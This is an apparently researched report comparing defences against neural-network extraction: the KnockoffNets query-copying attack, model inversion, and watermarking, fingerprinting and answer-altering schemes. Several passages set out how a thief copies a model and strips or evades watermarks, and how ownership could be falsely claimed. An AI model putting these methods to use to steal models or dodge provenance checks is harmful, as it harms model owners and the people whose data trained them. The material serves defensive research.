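# Plug-in defences against neural network theft, compared with watermarking and other active defences

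## How a deployed model can be copied or made to reveal its training data

Model extraction, or model stealing, means training a copy of a machine-learning model from the answers it gives to queries. The attacker only has to send inputs and read outputs, as any paying customer of an online prediction service can, and doesn't need the file that holds the original. Most of the research dates from 2016 or later. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023) surveys more than 100 papers on attacks and defences.

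Owners care about copying because a good model is expensive to make, and someone who copies it avoids nearly all of that expense. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) points out that searching for the right architecture and training settings often costs more than the final training run, and that collecting the data adds to the expense.

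A model's owner can plant a watermark, a secret behaviour that helps them recognise a stolen copy later. They can also alter the model's answers so that a copy trained on them learns badly, or watch for suspicious accounts and cut them off. Another option is to add a lock, which keeps the model inaccurate for anyone who does not present a secret credential. Many of these defences require retraining the model, often on the original data, but plug-in defences attach to a finished model and need no retraining.

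### What a classifier returns

Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers. A classifier sorts an input into one of a fixed set of classes, such as bird species or traffic signs. In a neural network the input passes through layers of arithmetic governed by a great many numbers, the weights, which training has adjusted until the outputs fit a set of labelled examples. The last layer produces one raw score $z_i$ per class, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

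$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The $p_i$ are all positive and add up to 1. Given a photograph, a classifier for 200 bird species might return 0.70 for house sparrow, 0.25 for song sparrow and 0.05 spread over the other 198. The full list is the soft label, and the top entry alone, "house sparrow", is the hard label.

Soft labels are more useful for copying a model than the top label alone, because they include the probabilities of the other classes, which roughly indicate where the model's decision boundaries lie. They are informative even for images unrelated to the model's task. A classifier for 200 bird species has no correct answer for a photograph of a sofa, but it still returns 200 probabilities, and these depend on the same weights that it uses to distinguish sparrow species.

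### The KnockoffNets attack

*Knockoff Nets* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2018) showed that an attacker can copy a model without knowing its architecture, its training data or even what its classes mean.

The attacker begins by collecting images, and needs no labels for them. Orekondy and colleagues used the 1.2 million photographs of ImageNet, a public collection covering 1,000 categories, and in other runs 550,000 images from a second public collection, OpenImages. The attacker draws images at random, sends them to the victim, and records the soft label that comes back for each. After that comes ordinary training, with the victim's answers in the place where human labels would normally go. The attacker takes a public network that already handles ImageNet and adjusts its weights to reduce the cross-entropy,

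$$-\sum_k y_k \log \hat{y}_k$$

where $y_k$ is the victim's probability for class $k$ and $\hat{y}_k$ is the copy's. The sum is smallest when the two lists match, so training pulls the copy towards the victim's whole pattern of confidence. The finished copy is the surrogate model.

Orekondy and colleagues tested this attack on four victim models, which recognised everyday objects, birds, indoor scenes and grades of diabetic eye disease. After 60,000 random queries, the surrogates reached 81% to 96% of their victims' accuracy. The bird surrogate trained on ImageNet pictures scored 68.0% against the victim's 76.5%, although only about 1% of the bird classes had a counterpart among the ImageNet categories. A variant that uses previous answers to choose the next images needed only 10,000 queries to match that accuracy on birds when the image pool included the victim's training pictures, but it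 gained little with unrelated pictures.

They also copied a commercial service that reports facial characteristics. With $30 worth of queries, the surrogate reached 0.76 to 0.82 of the service's performance. Such services charged $1 to $2 per thousand queries at the time, so even the 60,000 queries used in the main experiments would have cost at most $120.

Atli, Szyller and colleagues (2019) independently repeated the work in *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*. They attacked five victims and recovered 0.75 to 0.97 of their accuracy, which broadly confirms the original result. They also found conditions that weaken the attack. All five victims, like the surrogates, had started from a public ImageNet-trained network. Against a small traffic-sign model trained from scratch, recovery dropped from 0.97 to 0.59. Poorly chosen images also reduced accuracy. When the team queried the other victims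 with only retina scans, the surrogates were between 3.9% and 41.9% accurate.

Returning only the hard label is about the simplest countermeasure there is, and the evidence on it conflicts. For a victim with 256 classes, Orekondy and colleagues found that surrogates kept 0.76 to 0.84 of the original performance. Returning the top five probabilities brought that back to 0.96, and rounding every probability to two decimals cost the attacker almost nothing. Atli and colleagues measured a much larger loss from hard labels on the same object classes:

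| Victim's task | Classes | Victim's accuracy | Surrogate, soft labels | Surrogate, hard labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (Caltech) | 256 | 74.6% | 68.5% | 41.9% |
| Bird species (CUBS) | 200 | 77.2% | 54.8% | 18.0% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 43 | 98.1% | 92.4% | 91.6% |
| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR10) | 10 | 94.6% | 71.1% | 53.6% |
| Diabetic eye disease | 5 | 71.1% | 59.3% | 54.7% |

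Atli and colleagues attribute the pattern to the number of classes, since a hard label discards more information when there are many classes. This explanation fits the bird and traffic-sign results but not CIFAR10, where the surrogate lost more than 17 points with only ten classes. Returning only hard labels weakens the attack but does not stop it, and it also deprives honest customers of confidence scores.

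Natural photographs are only one source of queries. Some attackers distort a few images from the victim's domain to probe the boundaries between classes. Others train a generative network to produce the images, so they don't have to collect any. According to *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), this takes millions of queries, while KnockoffNets needs thousands. When the target is a language model, training on its outputs is usually called distillation.

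### Stolen weights and model inversion

An attacker who builds a surrogate from queries alone cannot recover the original file. Jagielski and colleagues explain why for networks built from ReLU units, a very common type. Multiplying the weights and bias feeding into a neuron by a positive number $c$ and dividing the weights leading out of it by $c$ leaves every output of the network unchanged, as does reordering the neurons. Many different files therefore behave identically, and queries cannot reveal which one the owner has. At best, an attacker can get a functionally equivalent model, one that agrees with the victim on every possible input. Jagielski and colleagues achieved this for two-layer networks with very precise outputs, and proved that in the worst case the number of queries needed grows exponentially with the network's width.

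Model inversion reveals private training data, unlike extraction, which produces a working model. The attacker picks a target, such as the class "employee 17" in a face-recognition model, starts from a random image, and repeatedly alters it to raise the model's probability for that class. If this works, the image comes to recognisably resemble someone whose photographs the owner trained on. Answers to queries can guide the search, but gradients, which show directly how each pixel should change, guide it better if the attacker can compute them. Stealing the weight file requires a break-in or a leak rather than queries, and it gives the attacker both the exact model and its gradients.

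Extraction can also be a step towards other attacks. Some attackers copy a model for its commercial value, while others study the copy in private to find inputs that fool the original or to work out whose data it was trained on.

### Where the model runs and who attacks it

In a cloud service, the model runs on servers that the owner or a hosting company controls. Customers typically pay per query and see only inputs and outputs (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025, *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*). The attacker is a paying customer or an outsider who opens an account. The owner sees every query and can log it, price it, refuse it or change the answer, so every kind of defence is at least possible, but attackers are hard to tell from other customers. *FDINET* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2023) covers attackers who spread their queries over several accounts and attackers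 who add dummy queries to make their traffic look normal. The distillation campaigns made public in 2026 took place in this setting.

Edge deployment puts the model on a customer's device or premises. Hospitals and banks may insist on this to keep their data in-house, and some applications need faster responses than a distant server can provide. In *LymphNode*, Pei, Liu and Liu (2026) describe an owner who trains the model, an operator who runs it on the device, and end-users who get credentials from the operator. Their attacker is an outsider without a credential who can reach the device's query interface and send as many queries as the hardware will process. The attacker also knows the architecture and how the defence generally works. A trusted runtime, such as signed firmware, is supposed to prevent anyone from reading the model's memory or changing its code.

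The scheme depends heavily on that runtime. Pei and colleagues argue that defences which alter answers cannot work at the edge, because no server stands between the model and the attacker. But a runtime trustworthy enough to enforce a lock could presumably round or distort the answers too. The owner's main loss at the edge is the ability to see queries, and with it the chance to compare accounts or raise the price. The scheme also underestimates the risk from the operator, who has valid credentials and gets accurate answers, so the lock would not stop them from training a surrogate on those answers as any cloud customer could.

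Finally, the attacker may hold the weights, either as a device operator who has got past the runtime or as an outsider who has stolen the file. Hardware can also leak the model. Jagielski and colleagues cite work by Batina and others, who recovered a neural network from the power consumption of the chip running it, and Zhao and colleagues list electromagnetic emissions and cache timing as further channels. An attacker with the weights can run the model privately, compute gradients, retrain it on new data, and try to remove whatever the owner added. Limiting queries or altering the server's answers doesn't prevent any of this. A watermark that survives in the weights may still help, as may a lock that makes the weights useless without the secret.

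### "Post-hoc", "active" and "passive"

In papers on these defences, "post-hoc" sometimes means that the owner adds the defence after training, and sometimes that the defence comes into use after a theft. Pei and colleagues use both senses in a single abstract, where they fault watermarking for offering only post-hoc provenance and then present their own lock as a post-hoc framework. The two properties are independent. An owner can train a watermark into a model from the start and need it only once a copy turns up, or add a lock to a finished model before anyone has tried to steal it. The rest of this report uses the clearer term "plug-in" for a defence added without retraining, and "after a theft" for the other sense.

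Researchers also define "active" and "passive" differently. Pei and colleagues call watermarks and fingerprints (identifying traits that a model already has) passive, because both only help to prove ownership later, and they call locks and altered answers active. Yao and colleagues also class altered answers as active, but they reserve "passive" for systems that monitor queries and put watermarks in a separate class of "post-stealing" defences. Oliynyk and colleagues class both monitoring and watermarking as reactive, because they detect an attack, and contrast them with proactive methods, which try to prevent one.

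A broad definition of "active defence" causes the least trouble. It covers any defence that changes the model, its answers or who may have access to them, so it includes watermarking but not fingerprinting. Where the difference matters, it is safer to name the mechanism.

### Measuring a copy and a defence

Surrogate accuracy is the share of test inputs that the copy classifies correctly. Papers often divide it by the victim's accuracy, which is where ratios such as 0.81 and 0.96 come from. Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the copy gives the same answer as the victim, right or wrong. For a target $t$, a surrogate $s$ and a reference set of inputs $X$,

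$$\text{fidelity}(s) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \mathbb{1}[s(x) = t(x)]$$

where the term in the sum is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they do not. The two measures can come apart. Two models that are each right 90% of the time may agree on as few as 80% of inputs, if they make their mistakes in different places. A thief who wants to sell a rival service needs accuracy. Someone who wants to find inputs that fool the original needs fidelity, since the copy has to share its errors.

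Even high fidelity leaves room for models to disagree on individual predictions. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji, 2026) extracted models of US census data with KnockoffNets and a second attack, then made thousands of variants of each surrogate by randomly switching off a small share of its units. Under KnockoffNets, fidelity to the victim stayed above 0.91. But on income prediction, with at most 3% of units off, the most deviant variant disagreed with the reference model on 8% to 10% of people.

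Baltz and colleagues also report that 20% to 100% of people receive conflicting predictions. A person is counted if even one variant out of 5,000 disagrees, so the figure is a poor measure of how far any two copies differ. The comparison is also among possible surrogates, not between a surrogate and its victim. Still, the result shows that fidelity is an average, and that anyone using a stolen model to decide individual cases cannot assume it will repeat the victim's decisions.

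The first things to compare between defences are the time and memory each adds to a query, and any accuracy that honest users lose.

Security is harder to measure. It should be judged by how much protection remains under an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows the defence and designs the attack around it. A test against an attacker who ignores the defence gives only an upper bound on that protection. If the defence alters the model's answers, an informed attacker may be able to undo the alteration. Oliynyk and colleagues found that many defences can be fooled or work only under specific conditions. Comparing results across papers is also risky. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025) reports that the field lacks well-established practices for evaluating attacks, and the table above shows how much results can depend on the set-up. For example, KnockoffNets does poorly on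 200 bird species with hard labels even when the model is undefended, so a defence tested that way will look strong even if it adds no protection.

Defences differ in the data the owner needs to set them up. Some require the whole original training set and a new training run. Others need only a small sample of inputs, called calibration data, and a few need no data. This requirement alone can determine which defence the owner chooses, because the owner may have lost the original data by the time the model is in use, or privacy law such as the EU's GDPR may restrict further use of it.

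## Watermarks and fingerprints that prove ownership after a theft

Owners use watermarks and fingerprints only after a suspicious model appears, and neither makes copying harder. An owner normally has to train a watermark into the model before release, but a fingerprint needs no such preparation.

Researchers first hid watermarks in a model's weights, starting in 2017. To check such a mark, the owner has to read the suspect model's weights, which a thief is unlikely to hand over, and a surrogate has different weights anyway. Most later schemes therefore use marks that the owner can check with ordinary queries.

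### A trigger-set watermark, step by step

*Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (Adi, Baum and colleagues, 2018) builds a watermark from a backdoor, hidden behaviour that makes a model give a chosen wrong answer on particular inputs. Attackers use backdoors for sabotage, but an owner can use one to identify a model as theirs.

The owner collects 100 abstract images unrelated to the model's task and assigns each a random class, such as "automobile". These images and labels form the trigger set, which the owner keeps secret. During training, the owner adds two trigger images to each batch, the group of examples that the network processes in one step. A large network has spare capacity, so it memorises the 100 labels while it learns the real task. To test a suspect model, the owner sends it the trigger images and measures the watermark success rate, which is the share of images for which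 the model returns the assigned class.

On CIFAR10, an unmarked model gave 7% of the planted answers, roughly what chance would produce with ten classes, and the marked model gave all of them. Test accuracy was 93.8% with the mark and 93.4% without it. On CIFAR100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, accuracy was 73.7% with the mark and 74.0% without it.

An owner can also take a finished model and continue training it with the trigger images mixed in. The mark works just as well at first but is easier to remove. Adi and colleagues fine-tuned marked models in four ways, giving the attacker as much data and training time as the owner. The harshest was to reset the last layer and retrain the whole network. Marks added at the start of training kept roughly the same success rate throughout, while a mark added later to a CIFAR100 model lost much of its strength. Either way, the owner has to train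 the model on the original data, so this is not a plug-in defence.

### Why extraction usually loses the mark

In all of those tests, the thief starts with the owner's weights. A surrogate instead learns only from the answers to queries, so it gets no example of the watermark to learn from if none of the queries resembles a trigger.

Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2020), in *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction*, illustrate this with a tiny network. Its two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, lie between 0 and 1, and it should answer 1 when they add up to more than 1. As a watermark, it should also answer 1 whenever $x_2 = -1$, a value that never occurs in normal use. With $R(x) = \max(0, x)$ for a ReLU unit, and $\sigma$ for a function that turns positive scores into the answer 1 and negative scores into 0 (after rounding), this network does both:

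$$y = \sigma\big(R(x_1) + 2R(x_2) - R(x_2 + 2) + 1\big)$$

For ordinary inputs the score simplifies to $x_1 + x_2 - 1$, which is correct. At $x_2 = -1$ it is just $x_1$, which is never negative, so the watermark works. A thief who trains a copy on the network's answers to ordinary inputs gets

$$y = \sigma\big(0.96\,R(x_1) + 1.08\,R(x_2) - 1\big)$$

The copy is almost identical to the victim on every input the thief queried. But at $x_2 = -1$ its score is at most $-0.04$, so it outputs 0 and the mark is lost. The thief could remove the mark without looking for it or knowing it existed.

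The same thing happens in real networks. Jia and colleagues had watermarked models label their own training data, then trained surrogate models on those labels. On handwritten digits, the success rate of a conventional trigger-set watermark fell from almost 100% in the victim to 0.3% in the surrogate. On spoken commands, it fell from 99% to under 4%.

However, the thief's choice of queries affects how much of a watermark survives. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *T2S*, tested a simple trigger-set mark on CIFAR10 and found that only 1% of it survived KnockoffNets with soft labels. When the thief instead used 20 million images from a generative network, 85% survived. Presumably the artificial images differed enough from natural photographs to capture the model's behaviour on triggers as well.

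### Tying the mark to the main task

Jia and colleagues found that trigger images activated different neurons from ordinary images, and fewer of them, in a small watermarked network. In effect, the network contained two models, and extraction copied only the one that handled ordinary images. Their remedy, Entangled Watermarks, trains the network to process both kinds of image with the same neurons.

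The owner picks a source class and an unrelated target class, stamps a small pattern on images of the source class, and labels them as the target. For example, a handwritten "1" with a white square might become a "9". The owner then needs a measure of how thoroughly the network mixes these triggers with genuine 9s. Jia and colleagues use the soft nearest neighbour loss. For $N$ points $x_i$, each belonging to a group $y_i$ (here, triggers or genuine 9s), it is

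$$\text{SNNL} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \log \frac{\sum_{j \neq i,\; y_j = y_i} e^{-\|x_i - x_j\|^2 / T}}{\sum_{k \neq i} e^{-\|x_i - x_k\|^2 / T}}$$

The fraction compares a point's closeness to its own group with its closeness to all points, and $T$ sets how strongly near neighbours dominate. If the groups form separate clusters, the fraction is near 1 and the loss near 0. If they overlap, the loss rises. Training normally minimises a loss, but here the owner wants overlap, so the term enters with a minus sign:

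$$L = L_{CE} - \kappa \sum_{l} \text{SNNL}\big([X_w^{(l)}, X_c^{(l)}],\, Y',\, T^{(l)}\big)$$

$L_{CE}$ is ordinary cross-entropy. $X_w^{(l)}$ and $X_c^{(l)}$ are the network's internal representations of the triggers and of the genuine target images at layer $l$, and $Y'$ labels each one as trigger or target. A larger $\kappa$ makes the mark more robust but lowers accuracy. The owner uses this combined loss only on batches that contain triggers and trains normally on the rest.

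Across six tests, the watermark had an average success rate of 38% in surrogates, compared with 6% for the conventional mark. Its rate ranged from 19% on CIFAR10 to 66% on handwritten digits. Even at 19%, an owner can support a claim of theft with under 100 queries, because an unmarked model so rarely gives the planted answer. The watermark lowered accuracy by 0.8 points on average and about 3 points in the worst case, and training had to process 1.5 to 2 times as much data.

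Lv, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *MEA-Defender*, build the triggers out of the main task itself. On CIFAR10 they cut out part of one photograph, paste it onto another so that the result combines an airplane and a car, and train the model to call the composite a bird. A thief who wants a copy that recognises airplanes and cars has to query with images containing the same features. The training loss has several parts:

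$$L = \alpha_1 L_{utility} + \alpha_2\,(\beta_1 L_{com} + \beta_2 L_{ver}) + \alpha_3 L_{eva}$$

$L_{utility}$ is the loss on the ordinary task, and $L_{ver}$ trains the model to answer "bird" for composites. $L_{com}$ keeps the output for a composite $x_{wm}$ close to the outputs for its ingredients, $x_{s_i}$ and $x_{s_j}$:

$$L_{com} = KL\big(f(x_{wm}), f(x_{s_i})\big) + KL\big(f(x_{wm}), f(x_{s_j})\big)$$

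where $KL$ measures how far apart two probability distributions are. This keeps the mark within the range of outputs that a surrogate has to learn anyway. Finally, $L_{eva}$ uses airplanes and cars combined in other ways and trains the model to give one of the true classes, so that someone who experiments with random mixtures doesn't stumble on the mark. $L_{com}$ and $L_{ver}$ plainly conflict, since the output should resemble that for an airplane or a car and yet have "bird" on top. An algorithm adjusts the weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ during training to find a compromise.

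Surrogates gave the planted answer 83% of the time on average, well above the 30% that Lv and colleagues treat as evidence of theft. However, Mei and colleagues could not establish a reliable baseline for the method. They point out that the original paper reports both 84% and 71% for what they take to be identical conditions, and they got lower success rates than most of those reported when they ran the published code. They also tried composite triggers without the special losses. On CIFAR10 the surrogates then gave the planted answer only 31% of the time, so the composite triggers have little effect on their own.

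### Attempts to remove or evade the mark

A thief who suspects a watermark can attack it. Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *SoK*, tested published schemes against a common set of removal attacks and concluded that none was robust in practice. Zhu, Liang and colleagues, in *Reliable Model Watermarking*, adopt their grouping of the attacks. A thief can modify the model, for instance by fine-tuning it or by pruning, which deletes the weights or neurons that contribute least. They can also transform or screen inputs so that triggers don't produce the planted answer, or extract a fresh copy of the model.

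Entangled Watermarks resisted pruning well. The thief had to sacrifice more than 40 points of accuracy to push the watermark's success rate below 20%. An adaptive attack worked better when Jia and colleagues gave the attacker every detail of the scheme except the source and target classes. The attacker used the entangling loss in reverse to separate triggers from ordinary images. On pictures of clothing, the success rate fell from 49% to 6% when the attacker guessed the classes correctly, and to 23% when they guessed wrong. Jia and colleagues argue that trying every pair takes $K(K-1)$ training runs for $K$ classes, which defeats the purpose of stealing. With ten classes, that means 90 runs, which would deter someone copying an expensive model but would not cost much for the small networks in these experiments.

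Jia and colleagues also tested a thief who runs the copy as an online service and gives random answers to unusual inputs. One detector caught more than 99% of the triggers but lowered accuracy on ordinary inputs by 7 points. The researchers count this as a failed attack, but some thieves might well accept a slightly worse product if nobody could trace it.

Zhu and colleagues object that these marks harm the owner's model. A network that memorises wrong labels learns to associate certain features with certain wrong answers. An attacker can exploit this by searching for a small change to an image that makes the model misclassify it, without finding the exact trigger. Zhu and colleagues suggest using a generative model to produce images that ordinary classifiers get wrong, and training the protected model to get them right. The owner can then recognise the model by its unusually accurate answers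 on these images.

*T2S*, short for "Tuning to Survive", is a more recent attempt to make a mark survive extraction. The owner rehearses the theft during training. Alongside the real model, with weights $\theta_T$, the owner keeps a simulated stolen copy, with weights $\theta_S$, and repeatedly trains it a little further on the real model's answers:

$$\theta_S \leftarrow \theta_S - \lambda \frac{\partial L_{KD}}{\partial \theta_S}$$

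$L_{KD}$ is the difference between the two models' outputs on ordinary images, and $\lambda$ is the step size. The owner then shows the trigger set to the simulated copy and measures its error, $L_{WM}$. Because the copy's weights now depend on the real model's answers, the chain rule gives the change to the real model that would make the next copy inherit more of the mark:

$$\frac{\partial L_{WM}}{\partial \theta_T} = \frac{\partial L_{WM}}{\partial \theta_S} \cdot \frac{\partial \theta_S}{\partial \theta_T}$$

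The owner applies that change, together with the usual training loss to protect accuracy, and starts the next round.

Mei and colleagues attacked the protected models using KnockoffNets with 50,000 queries. On CIFAR10, surrogates gave the planted answer 99.9% of the time with soft labels and 97.6% with hard labels, compared with 0.6% for Entangled Watermarks with hard labels. On CIFAR100, the rates were 95% with soft labels and 69% with hard labels. The protected CIFAR10 model lost about half a percentage point of accuracy. Neither extracting a second surrogate from the first nor moderate pruning weakened the mark.

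The mark weakened when Mei and colleagues trained a smaller model on both the protected model's answers and the true labels, with its success rate falling to 74% on CIFAR10 and 81% on CIFAR100. True labels contain no trace of the mark, so a thief who can label some of the data independently can partly evade it. The removal attacks were also limited to a thief who knows that a watermark exists but not what form it takes. Given how earlier schemes fared, it would be unwise to expect a 99.9% success rate against a thief who has read the paper.

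The rehearsal also adds to the time and memory needed for training. For a fairly small network on a single graphics card, one pass over CIFAR10 took 425 seconds and 4.9 GB of memory. Larger batches took less time but used up to 17.6 GB.

### Fingerprints that leave the model unchanged

An owner who cannot retrain the model can use a fingerprint instead. *IPGuard* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2019) bases its fingerprint on the model's decision boundary, the set of inputs for which two classes tie as the top prediction. Even models with similar accuracy have different boundaries, so inputs near one model's boundary tend to be classified differently by another model.

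To find such an input, the owner picks two classes $i$ and $j$, starts from an image that the model assigns to $i$, and adjusts it to minimise

$$R\big(Z_i(x) - Z_j(x) + k\big) + R\big(\max_{t \neq i,j} Z_t(x) - Z_i(x)\big)$$

where $Z_i(x)$ is the raw score for class $i$. The first term reaches zero when $j$ leads $i$ by at least $k$, and the second when no other class scores above $i$. The search stops there, with the image just on $j$'s side of the border. A small $k$ gives points so close to the border that slight changes to a stolen model alter its answers. With a large $k$, unrelated models start to agree as well. The owner collects 100 such images with their labels and calls a suspect pirated if it matches enough of them. On an ImageNet model each image took about 76 seconds to find.

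Cao and colleagues tested this on 39 copies that they had fine-tuned, retrained or pruned, and on 170 unrelated models. The fingerprints identified the altered copies without flagging the unrelated models. But every altered copy began with the owner's weights, whereas a surrogate's boundary only approximates the victim's. The results are therefore good evidence that fingerprints can identify a model whose file was stolen, but weak evidence that they can identify a surrogate built from queries.

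*Dataset Inference* (Maini, Yaghini and Papernot, 2021) relies on the training data instead. Training tends to push examples away from the decision boundary, so a model's predictions are slightly more confident on images it was trained on than on new ones. A surrogate trained on the victim's answers inherits some of this difference. It is too small to be reliable for a single image, but it becomes clear when the owner averages over many.

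An owner who can only query the suspect model takes a private training image and adds increasing noise in a random direction until the model's answer changes. The distance roughly measures how far the image lies from the boundary. The owner repeats this for 30 directions per image, using both private and public images. A small network, trained on the same measurements from the owner's own model, converts the distances into scores, and a statistical test compares the scores of the private images with those of the public ones. The table gives the p-values when the test uses ten private images. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the suspect had no connection to the private data.

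| Suspect model | CIFAR10 | CIFAR100 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the victim | $10^{-42}$ | $10^{-44}$ |
| Fine-tuned copy | $10^{-27}$ | $10^{-10}$ |
| New model trained on the stolen dataset | $10^{-10}$ | $10^{-14}$ |
| Surrogate, soft labels | $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-1}$ |
| Surrogate, hard labels | $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-1}$ |
| Independent model | 0.675 | 1 |

The test gives very strong evidence against stolen files and stolen data. It is much weaker against surrogates, and on CIFAR100 ten images are not enough to prove theft. Maini and colleagues report that revealing up to 50 images is enough in most cases. However, the owner has to send every image used in the test to the suspect model's operator, which is a problem if the private data are medical scans. The owner must also have kept the training set.

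### False claims of ownership

The same techniques can help someone claim a model they did not make. A fraudster could send random images to another company's model, record its answers, and present the list as a secret trigger set, which the model would match perfectly.

Adi and colleagues prevent this with a cryptographic commitment. The owner publishes a string computed from the triggers and their labels. Nobody can read the triggers from the string, and the owner cannot swap them later. If the string goes onto a time-stamped public record, such as a blockchain, before any dispute, the owner can't have invented the triggers afterwards. In a dispute, the owner reveals the triggers and labels to a judge, who checks that they match the string, that the planted labels are wrong, and that the suspect model gives nearly all of them. A fraudster who has to commit before seeing the model can only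 guess which wrong labels it will give.

A thief might also add a second watermark to a stolen model, so that both parties can pass the ownership test. Timestamps should settle most of these disputes, since the true owner can register before release. Jia and colleagues also offer a technical test, in which they pruned a doubly marked surrogate and fine-tuned it on answers from the original model. The thief's mark disappeared before they removed 10% of the neurons, while the owner's mark remained.

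Registering triggers in advance does not rule out false ownership claims. The security proof by Adi and colleagues assumes that an unrelated model answers at random on meaningless trigger images, but images altered to fool one classifier often fool others in the same way. A fraudster could register a set of these images, with a genuine timestamp, and later claim any model that makes the expected mistakes. To catch this, a judge would have to run the claimed triggers on several independently trained models and reject the claim if those match too. Lv and colleagues set their 30% threshold by comparing marked models with clean ones, which guards against coincidental matches but not against triggers chosen to cheat.

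Fingerprints can lead to false accusations even when nobody commits fraud. Zhu and colleagues describe them as prone to false alarms. Dataset inference detects shared training data, so a competitor's model lawfully trained on the same public photographs would probably test positive. The independent model in the table was trained on separate data, so it doesn't test this case.

### What a claim requires

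The owner must be able to query a suspect model to bring a claim, so they can't test a copy that the thief keeps private.

The owner also needs someone to enforce the claim. Cao and colleagues treat a match as grounds for collecting other evidence and filing a lawsuit. Adi and colleagues assume a trusted judge, partly because a thief who learns the triggers can retrain the copy to answer them correctly. An owner who expects several disputes can plant several trigger sets and reveal one each time, although every extra set uses up some of the model's capacity. Adi and colleagues also sketch a protocol that proves the mark is present without revealing the triggers. With either measure, the thief can still use or sell the copy until a court or a hosting company intervenes.

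## Watermarks added to a finished model's answers

An owner who cannot retrain a model can still watermark its copies, because a thief trains the copy on labels from the owner's server. Changing some of those labels watermarks the copy without changing the original model. It also avoids a weakness of trigger-set watermarks, which are usually lost when a model is extracted. *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers* (2026) reports that copies trained on hard labels lost their trigger-set watermarks in every configuration, across four datasets.

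### Giving a few wrong answers

Szyller, Atli and colleagues (2019), in *DAWN*, give every customer wrong answers to a tiny, secret fraction of queries. For each input $x$, the server computes a keyed hash, a 256-bit number that looks random to anyone without the secret key $K$. It marks the query if the first half of the hash, read as a number, satisfies

$$\text{HMAC}(K, x)_{[0,127]} < r_w \times 2^{128}$$

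where $r_w$ is the fraction of queries to mark. The second half decides how the server shuffles the largest class probabilities, so that a wrong class comes out on top. A surrogate with enough capacity memorises these wrong labels as exceptions. The owner keeps a record of them and later uses them as a trigger set, which also identifies the account that made the copy.

The hash depends only on the input, so the same picture gets the same answer from every account, and splitting the queries among accounts does not remove the mark. But a slightly altered picture would have a different hash, so a thief could send near-duplicates and discard any picture whose answer changes. To prevent this, Szyller and colleagues propose hashing a coarse summary of the model's internal features instead of the picture. The owner does not have to train anything for this, but needs about 5,000 of the training images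 to calibrate the summary. On handwritten digits, more than 85% of the triggers survived small distortions.

The owner needs very few triggers. Suppose a suspect model fails the test if it matches at least half of them. If an unrelated model with $m$ classes matches each planted label with probability $1/m$, the chance of a false accusation with $T$ triggers is

$$P = \sum_{i=0}^{\lfloor T/2 \rfloor} \binom{T}{i}\left(\frac{m-1}{m}\right)^{i}\left(\frac{1}{m}\right)^{T-i}$$

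where $i$ counts the mismatches. Szyller and colleagues wanted this chance to stay below about $5 \times 10^{-26}$, low enough to check the marks of a million customers. That takes 27 triggers for 256 classes and 109 for ten. Spread over the 25,000 to 160,000 queries that their attacks used, the triggers make up 0.03% to 0.43% of answers, and honest users lose roughly that much accuracy.

Surrogates built with KnockoffNets gave 94% to 100% of the planted answers, and those built with an attack that uses artificial queries and hard labels gave 71% to 100%. A thief with plenty of natural images can still remove the mark by fine-tuning the surrogate or extracting a second copy from it. Szyller and colleagues argue that thieves are usually short of relevant data. That may be true for medical scans but is doubtful for everyday photographs.

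### Moving probability between classes

Chakraborty, Xing and colleagues (2022), in *DynaMarks*, object that even rare false answers are unacceptable in fields such as cancer diagnosis. Their method changes the probabilities but never the top class. When the top class $i$ has a probability between 0.9 and 1, the server draws a random amount $\Delta p$ between 0.01 and 0.19. It then picks a class $j$, using secret odds that the owner has set for class $i$, and moves that amount across:

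$$p_i \leftarrow p_i - \Delta p, \qquad p_j \leftarrow p_j + \Delta p$$

The top class keeps at least 0.71, so accuracy does not change at all.

To test a suspect, the owner runs a labelled test set through the suspect model, the original model, and the original with altered answers. For each true class $i$ and output class $j$, the owner compares the distributions of the returned probabilities. The measure is the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), which is larger the more two distributions differ:

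$$\eta = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \text{JSD}(D_{ij}^{\,original} \,\|\, D_{ij}^{\,suspect})}{\sum_{i,j} \text{JSD}(D_{ij}^{\,altered} \,\|\, D_{ij}^{\,suspect})}$$

A value above 1 means the suspect's answers resemble the altered answers more than the original ones. On three image tasks, every surrogate scored above 1. The scores were still 1.6 to 2.6 when the thief averaged 100 answers per image, pruned 10% of the surrogate's connections or used a different architecture. Three models trained without the altered answers scored 0.19 to 0.58.

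This method, which Chakraborty and colleagues designed for edge devices, also needs no training. A hardware random-number generator alters the answers, and a tamper-proof chip holds the secrets. The method could therefore work without a server, as long as the thief cannot bypass the hardware.

The evidence for the mark is weaker than the scores make it look. Chakraborty and colleagues assume that the thief holds some or all of the victim's own training images, and they don't test hard labels, which give only the top class. A thief who keeps only hard labels discards the mark completely, and the owner cannot run the test on a copy that returns only hard labels. The test may also wrongly identify an independent model as a copy. In the experiments, the secret odds favoured one class in ten and treated the other nine equally, so the alteration mostly makes the model look less confident. An independent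 model that is less confident might also score above 1, and three models are too few to rule this out.

### How Neural Honeytrace marks an answer

In *Neural Honeytrace*, Xu, Fang and colleagues (2026) combine both kinds of change, shifting the probabilities on many queries and replacing the top class on some. They observe that an image that partly resembles a backdoor's trigger gets a slightly higher probability for the planted class. They argue that this is how marks such as MEA-Defender's reach a surrogate even though the thief never sends a trigger, because the surrogate learns that the probability rises with the resemblance and applies the pattern to the full trigger. Neural Honeytrace uses arithmetic to create the same pattern in the answers of a model that has no watermark.

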